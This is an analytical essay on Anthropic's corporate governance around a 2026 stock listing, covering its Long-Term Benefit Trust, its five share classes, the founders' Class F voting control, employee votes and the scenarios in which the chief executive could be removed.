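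How easily shareholders could reach these thresholds depended on who held the votes. In 2024 Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told TIME that Amazon and Google owned no voting shares and so would not count towards a supermajority. This removed the two most obvious threats to the Trust, but it also increased the founders' share of the votes. Weinberg and Pau (2026), in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, reported that Dario Amodei owned only about 2% of the company, and he had said that the seven co-founders' stakes were roughly equal, so together they would have owned about 14%. If a fifth of Anthropic's shares were non-voting, the founders would have had about 17.5% of the votes, enough to block an 85% vote alone.

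On those assumptions, investors couldn't have ended the trust without help from the founders. The three-vote route needed 75% of the founders' shares, or six of seven equal holders, so any two co-founders could have blocked it. The trust was therefore most at risk if nearly all the founders sided with investors, as they might have done if the trustees had tried to dismiss a successful chief executive.

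The Anthropic employee who answered critics online thought they were misreading the charter. He argued that the Class T shares entitled the trust to appoint a majority of the board, and that nobody could change that without the trust's approval. But he added an exception for "extremely difficult amendments to the Trust arrangements", so his position was closer to the critics' than it first appeared.

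The September 2026 charter supports him, at least on the shares themselves. According to loops, nothing in it let shareholders override the trust, and converting the Class T share into an ordinary one required both the trust's consent and a supermajority. AI Lab Watch had noticed similar wording in 2024 and couldn't reconcile it with the thresholds. If Anthropic's failsafe still existed, loops concluded, it must have been in the trust agreement.

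That would explain how both sides could be right. The charter protected the share, but the trust agreement governed the trustees who voted it. Shareholders who could rewrite the agreement might have replaced the trustees or given them new instructions, and then used the share to elect a majority of the board without amending the charter.

Anthropic hadn't published the trust agreement, so outsiders couldn't check its terms or rely on them. From 2024 critics asked the company to release it, or at least the terms on how the trust's powers could change, and to promise to announce any changes. One critic suggested having an independent auditor read the agreement and report on it instead. He suspected that the terms were weak, because he could hardly imagine how publishing strong ones would hurt the company. But companies keep agreements private for many reasons, so the secrecy wasn't much evidence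 of weak terms.

The voting agreement was private too. The charter implied that the trust was a party to it, and loops thought it might require the trust to appoint directors in certain ways. As late as 22 October 2026, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* report, described the trust as opaque and its terms as undisclosed. Four days later Anthropic filed its registration statement, which introduced the Class F share for the founders.

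AI Lab Watch also worried about a clause that let the company, and groups of shareholders who had held large enough stakes for long enough, enforce the trust. An independent source later told it that this was normal in Delaware and would matter only if the trustees broke their own rules. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries to sue on its behalf, so someone else needs that right. But the clause gave it to those the trust was supposed to restrain, who had good reason to sue trustees for doing too much but little reason to sue them for doing nothing. The state attorneys general who supervise OpenAI's foundation have no comparable role at Anthropic's trust, which Delaware law treats as non-charitable.

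### Would the trustees have acted?

The trustees had better access to information than most outside overseers. Under their agreement with the company, they could ask for any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. The company could refuse for reasons such as protecting confidential customer information or avoiding effort clearly out of proportion to the benefit. In its safety policy, Anthropic also promised them quarterly reports on how well it was following the policy, and they received assessments of new models' capabilities and safeguards before the models were released. Weinberg and Pau reported that the trustees often attended board meetings.

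Most of this information came from the managers the trustees were overseeing. A trustee with another full-time job would have found it hard to notice what a report left out. One critic therefore proposed that the trust hire its own staff, that some trustees work full time, and that a safety researcher whom Anthropic couldn't dismiss report to them directly.

The trustees also had to consult the chief executive and the directors about new appointments to the trust and consider their views, though they didn't have to follow them. This gave him much less influence than Altman has at OpenAI as a member of the foundation's board. Over several years, though, it could produce a group of trustees he had no objection to, because someone known for wanting to replace him would have had trouble being appointed.

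The trustees' pay had mixed effects on their independence. When Bernanke joined, Anthropic said that trustees held no equity, had no share in its profits and received pay only for their time and service. Unlike OpenAI's foundation, they wouldn't have lost billions if a dismissal had caused the company's value to fall. But Weinberg and Pau put the pay at hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, which many people would not want to lose. Each trustee's re-election depended on the other trustees, so one who wanted to challenge management needed to stay on good terms with them.

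Cuéllar's departure showed another way a trustee could come to depend on the company. He left the trust in August 2026, seven months after joining, to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. There is no sign that the prospect of a job affected anything he did as a trustee, but trustees who know the company might hire them have a reason to avoid a fight with its chief executive. A ban on working for Anthropic for some years after leaving the trust would have removed that reason, though it would also have deterred some candidates.

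Critics also questioned the trustees' expertise. After Matheny and Christiano left, Kingston thought that foreign policy and economic disruption were well covered by the remaining trustees but that the danger of losing control of AI was covered less well, though he noted that Bernanke had endorsed a book arguing that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. The directors the trust chose had mostly run large companies, so they were probably well qualified to judge an executive's honesty or competence but less qualified to judge whether the company's researchers were underestimating a technical danger.

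By October 2026 there was no public record of the trust removing a director, rejecting a management proposal or criticising the company. Bahl and Robinson both praised Anthropic's leadership when they left. This is weak evidence about what the trustees would have done in a crisis. Anthropic had said it expected the trust to deal mainly with extreme events and stay out of ordinary commercial decisions, and the trustees may have settled disagreements in private, as the guardians of Ben & Jerry's did for twenty years. But the trust had never had to show that it was willing to dismiss a chief executive, as OpenAI's nonprofit board had done at least once.

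After Altman's firing, Israel assured investors that the same thing couldn't happen at Anthropic, which may have made the chief executive's dismissal less likely. Critics argued that this assurance weakened the trust, because an overseer's power depends partly on whether people expect it to act. The Anthropic employee replied that TIME's account was wrong in several ways. He wrote that all directors have the same legal duties, but those the trust appoints probably have a very different financial stake in the company from the chief executive's, so their incentives differ.

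One critic suggested a step that required no new staff or trustees. Dario Amodei could tell his employees clearly that he wouldn't manoeuvre aggressively against the board or the trust if they tried to remove him, and that employees shouldn't join any effort to undermine them. The critic considered staff loyalty a major source of Amodei's power, so such a statement would have made it harder for him to use that loyalty later. It wouldn't have bound him legally, but it would have addressed the danger that the charter couldn't, a staff revolt like the one that returned Altman to office. The critic doubted that Amodei had ever made such a statement.

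## Who can remove Anthropic's founders since the listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 under a new charter. The Long-Term Benefit Trust still elects most of the board, and the board can still dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive. But he and his six co-founders now choose the other directors, and they may be able to overrule the trust if enough employees side with them.

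The listing also made the trust agreement public, which critics had wanted since 2024. Anthropic filed it with the Securities and Exchange Commission in October, along with the founders' agreement, as Rijo reported in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026). Listed companies must also promptly disclose changes to their charters, so Anthropic would now find it harder to alter the rules quietly.

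### The five share classes

Two of Anthropic's five classes of stock carry a financial interest in the company. The other three exist only to give their holders votes.

| Class | Who holds it | Share of the general vote | Special power |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | 49.9% between them | None |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None | None |
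| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | Votes on "certain limited matters" |
| F | Founder LLC, a company of the seven co-founders | 50.1% | None |
| T | The trust | None | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |

*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Amazon held 14.6% of the stock after the offering and Google 13.4%. Together they own 28% of Anthropic, but they can't vote for its directors because they hold Class N shares. A Class N share generally becomes a Class A share when its owner sells it to an unaffiliated buyer, so Amazon and Google can pass votes to other investors by selling their shares.

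New stock can't dilute the founders' 50.1% of the general vote, and they can sell nearly all their own stock without losing it. Each co-founder owned about 240 million Class A shares at the time of the October filing. Lichtenberg notes that a founder can give away 98% of them and keep a say over the Class F share. If all seven did that, they would together own about 34 million shares, or roughly 0.2% of the company, and still have a majority of the general vote. Palantir's founders, who have a similar kind of share, must keep about 4% of their company.

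### Who fills the seven seats

Before the listing, common shareholders elected Dario and Daniela Amodei to the board, and investors with preferred shares elected a third director. Class A and Class F holders now elect all three together, so the founders' majority lets them choose all three, including the one investors used to elect. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a Reuters report on a draft of the filing, said the three would be the Amodeis and someone Anthropic hadn't yet named.

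The trust elects the other four directors through its Class T share, which doesn't expire. Anthropic's registration statement describes these directors as a majority of the board's authorised members. If the charter follows that wording, the founders can't weaken the trust by enlarging the board. On a board of fifteen, for example, the trust would elect at least eight.

However, the trust needs additional approval to fill one of its four seats. Zinner mentions this condition but doesn't say who gives the approval, which could determine whether Amodei is removable. Dismissing him at a full meeting of a seven-member board takes four votes, and the trust can fill only three seats on its own. If the founders could withhold approval for the fourth, they could leave the trust's directors one vote short. The risk would be smaller if someone independent of the founders gave the approval.

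The trustees still elect their own successors and can renew their one-year terms without limit, but they must notify the board's nominating and governance committee before they appoint anyone. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company", and Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over its board. KSL reports that Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee. She would learn of any new trustee in advance, including one who might favour dismissing her brother. The notice gives management time to object, but not the power to veto an appointment.

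The trustees' power over the company's decisions is also indirect. The filing denies them any authority over strategy or daily management, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). To stop the release of a dangerous model, they would have to persuade the directors or replace some of them. Bilanz, by contrast, wrote before the listing that the trust could stop such decisions.

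### How the founders decide their vote

The members of Founder LLC are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Ben Mann isn't a member, although Anthropic says it is "still fair" to call him a co-founder, as Dina noted in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (2026). A person's say over the Class F share therefore depends on belonging to the LLC, not on having helped start Anthropic.

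A majority of the members decides how to vote the share. Dario Amodei can't control the vote alone, and four of his co-founders could use it against him. But the Amodeis' combined influence grows as other founders leave.

| Founders in the LLC | Votes needed to direct Class F | Allies the two Amodeis need |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | None |

If the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Suppose six founders remain and divide three against three over whether Dario Amodei should keep his board seat. If 70% of the Class A votes go to another candidate, so do 70% of the Class F votes, and he loses the seat. Public shareholders can therefore decide an election only when the founders are deadlocked.

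According to Ya Libnan, a founder can lose LLC membership by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for "cause". If the board dismissed Amodei for poor judgment rather than for "cause", he would apparently keep his vote in the LLC and could help choose three of the directors who supervised his successor.

The rule on quitting discourages the founders from resigning in protest. The Class F share lapses if the LLC has fewer than three of them as members for 90 days. If five founders resigned over Amodei's dismissal and stayed away, they would end the voting majority that might have helped him return. Ya Libnan also mentions founders' "successors", who count towards the minimum, so the share could outlast the founders if the members can bring in replacements.

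Once the Class F share is gone, Class A holders will decide the general vote, and the board will become staggered, with directors in three groups of similar size serving three-year terms. A founder still on the board would lose the protection of Class F, but shareholders would normally need cause to remove a director before the end of a term. The trust would keep its Class T share. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the trust will run Anthropic once enough founders have left.

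### What the employees can decide

The Class E shares are the least familiar part of the design. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported in September that employees would break ties on some corporate issues. Popular AI says they vote on "specified protections". Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

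These accounts would fit together if employees' votes settled disputes between the founders and the trust over the trust's powers. This is an inference, and how much it would help the founders depends on how large a majority of employees they needed and whether they could end the trust or only reverse particular decisions. Under the charter in force until the listing process began, changing the trust's rights required very large shareholder majorities, which the founders couldn't reach without investors. If Mowshowitz is right, they would now need the support of their employees instead.

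Employees could be a serious check on the founders. Many know the technology better than any investor and would notice if the founders' account of a safety dispute were false. They would also be free to refuse to back the founders, which would leave the trust in place.

97% of OpenAI's staff signed a letter supporting Altman, which suggests that Anthropic's employees might also support founders who had been dismissed. The OpenAI letter had no legal force, but a similar majority at Anthropic might be able to vote with the founders to overrule the body that dismissed them. The employees would also own stock whose price might be falling, and their managers would include several of the people asking for their support.

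Employees who go to work for a rival lose their Class E stock and the vote that comes with it. Since the stock has no economic value, this wouldn't discourage anyone from leaving for better pay. But a researcher who joins a competitor because she no longer trusts Anthropic's leaders loses her vote, while colleagues who still trust them keep theirs.

### The votes of two charities

Amodei also controls votes on stock he doesn't own. Rijo found two irrevocable proxies among the exhibits. Through them, charities that hold Anthropic shares have given their votes to the chief executive.

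When the founders agree, the proxies make little difference because Class F already gives the founders a majority. The proxies matter more when the founders are deadlocked, because Class F then copies the Class A result, so every Class A vote, including the charities', counts about twice as much as usual. The proxies would also matter after Class F lapsed.

Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, or about 192 million shares at the October count. If the charities that receive those shares signed similar proxies, the founders could still vote the shares after giving them away.

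Dismissing Amodei might end the existing proxies. If they depend on his interest in keeping his job, as the proxy in Haft v. Haft did, the charities could perhaps revoke them once he lost the job. If they depend instead on his shareholding, his dismissal would not affect them.

### If the trust's directors dismiss Amodei

If the trust has filled all four of its seats, those directors can dismiss Amodei as chief executive by four votes to three, without a shareholder vote. The other three directors can't normally block them by staying away. If one of the four hesitates, the trustees can replace that director, though they may need the additional approval if the director holds the restricted seat.

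The founders couldn't undo this at the next election. Zuckerberg could replace Meta's entire board, but Anthropic's founders elect only three directors, who would probably have voted for Amodei anyway. Their best legal response would be to ask the employees to help them overrule the trust. If that worked and the founders could then change the board's majority, the new board could rehire Amodei.

The new management would face less financial pressure than its counterparts did at Uber or WeWork. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before the listing and expected to net about $117 billion from the share sales. About $70.7 billion of its contractual commitments fall due in the twelve months after September 2026. Investors who wanted Amodei back couldn't quickly leave the company short of cash.

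Suppliers have somewhat more leverage. Zinner points out that their contracts give them rights that their non-voting shares don't, such as conditions on when Anthropic can draw financing. Google can tie some of its funding to revenue targets, and $10 billion of its commitment remained after the listing. If customers left during a fight over the chief executive, Anthropic might lose access to part of that money. This would hurt, but it is a much weaker threat than Microsoft's offer to hire nearly all of OpenAI's staff. Anthropic's charter doesn't stop a rival from making the same offer to Anthropic's staff.

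### If the trust wants a founder's board seat

The trustees can't remove Dario or Daniela Amodei from the board. They have no vote in the general election, and Delaware law doesn't let directors remove another director. The trust's directors could probably remove Daniela Amodei as president and chair of the board, but she would remain a director.

Four of the seven founders could remove either Amodei from the board, because the Class F share alone carries a majority of the general vote. If both Amodeis resisted, four of the other five founders would have to agree. The founders left OpenAI together in 2020 and have run a company together since, so they would probably need strong evidence of wrongdoing, though they are also better placed than most outsiders to find it.

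This protection is new. Weinberg and Pau reported in August that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra voting power. A single seat has limited practical value because the trust's four directors can outvote the other three. But a dismissed chief executive could use the seat to keep arguing for his return, and the trust couldn't stop him without the founders' help.

### If the founders try to end the trust

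The founders can't end the trust with the Class F share alone. If the trust's directors hold all four seats, they can vote down a charter amendment, a merger or a move to another state before it reaches shareholders. Even if they approved an amendment, the trust would normally vote separately on any change that harmed its Class T rights. According to loops, the last charter before the listing also required the trust's consent to convert its share.

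That leaves the founders three options. They could persuade the trustees to give up some of their power. They could use the committee's advance notice to discourage appointments they disliked, and wait several years until the trustees were people who would agree. Or they could turn to the employees, the only option that might work against trustees determined to resist.

If the founders and employees can overrule the trust, both sides would have a reason to act quickly in a crisis. Trustees who suspected that the founders were preparing a vote would want to dismiss Amodei first. Founders who suspected a dismissal would want to hold their vote first. Waiting for a three-month inquiry, like the one WilmerHale later carried out at OpenAI, would be risky for either side. A one-year delay before any vote against the trust took effect would reduce the pressure to act quickly.

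The filing also provides for the Class T share disappearing or passing to a holder outside the trust. KSL quotes the provision's stated aim, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". In either case, the directors would still have to follow the terms on Anthropic's public benefit purpose. Those terms formally protect the mission, but they don't preserve anyone's power to remove a founder. A board could sincerely believe that keeping Amodei in office served the mission.

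### If public shareholders try either

Public shareholders can't dismiss Amodei or end the trust, even if they all vote together. In its registration statement, Anthropic warns Class A holders that their votes generally won't change any result, as Lichtenberg reports. The founders hold more than 50.1% of the general vote because they also own Class A shares. If about a third of Anthropic's stock is Class N, the founders hold around a seventh of the Class A shares, which would give them about 57% of the general vote.

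Even if the founders were deadlocked and public shareholders filled all three general seats, the trust's four directors could still keep Amodei as chief executive.

Under the earlier charter, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, 85% of the votes could change the trust's rights without its consent. If any such rule survived the listing and counts the Class F votes, then on the same figures investors can't reach the threshold without the founders, which protects the trust.

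Shareholders with at least $2 million of stock can still sue over how the directors balance profit against the company's purpose. That is about 24,000 shares at the offer price of $83, so many investment funds would qualify. Winning such a suit wouldn't by itself remove the chief executive.

### Why Anthropic changed the rules

Anthropic argues that its founders need protection from investors to pursue its mission. In the draft filing, it warned that the structure could lead to decisions that conflict with shareholders' financial interests. It also said it had chosen not to build image and video generators, despite their commercial appeal, so that it could use its computing power for research and safety. Shareholders with a majority of the general vote might have pressed for those products.

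The Class F share also helps to protect the trust, the only body outside the founders' control that can bring about Amodei's removal. The founders' ordinary shares would have been an unreliable defence, because if they give away 80% of their equity as promised, and the charities vote independently, their portion of the Class A votes will fall from about 14% to about 3%. Investors might then have gathered enough votes to attack the trust without them. With Class F, a hostile bidder or a group of impatient funds can't do that unless most of the founders agree.

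But Anthropic could have protected the trust by giving the founders a share whose only power was to veto changes to Class T, instead of a majority of the general vote. The share they received also secures their own board seats and lets them decide nearly every shareholder proposal. That makes sense if the founders are better stewards than anyone else, as Anthropic says they are, but it requires the public to trust them rather than the arrangement.

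Critics doubt that this confidence is justified. Popular AI objects that the structure concentrates authority over AI safety and access in a small group. Mowshowitz thinks the filing understates the danger of the technology and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also calls the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". If so, the trustees might recognise a dishonest chief executive more readily than one who honestly underestimates a technical risk.

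Shareholders sometimes push a company towards safety. The Reuters report in Ya Libnan points to Meta, a founder-controlled company that resisted shareholders' proposals on children's safety for years and in August 2026 agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about it. The report also notes that Anthropic at least divides power among seven people, whereas SpaceX concentrates it in Musk. Seven founders are more likely than one to include somebody who objects, though an objector needs three allies to change the vote.

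The change also weakens Anthropic's earlier assurances. In 2023, Anthropic said the trustees would have enough independence to balance the public's interests with those of shareholders. In June 2026, Amodei told Bloomberg that the trust could remove him through the board. That is still true of his job as chief executive, provided the additional approval doesn't prevent his removal, but his statement is now incomplete. In September, Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve the founders' special share, The Information reported. By November, Amodei had a board seat outside the trust's control and a vote in a group that might be able to overrule the trust.

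The trustees could probably have prevented this. The new charter needed the board's approval, and the trust could have had four of the seven directors by filling its empty seat. The trustees may have accepted Class F because it protects them from investors, or because they trust the founders, but it also gave the founders, whom they oversee, a power that might one day defeat the trustees.
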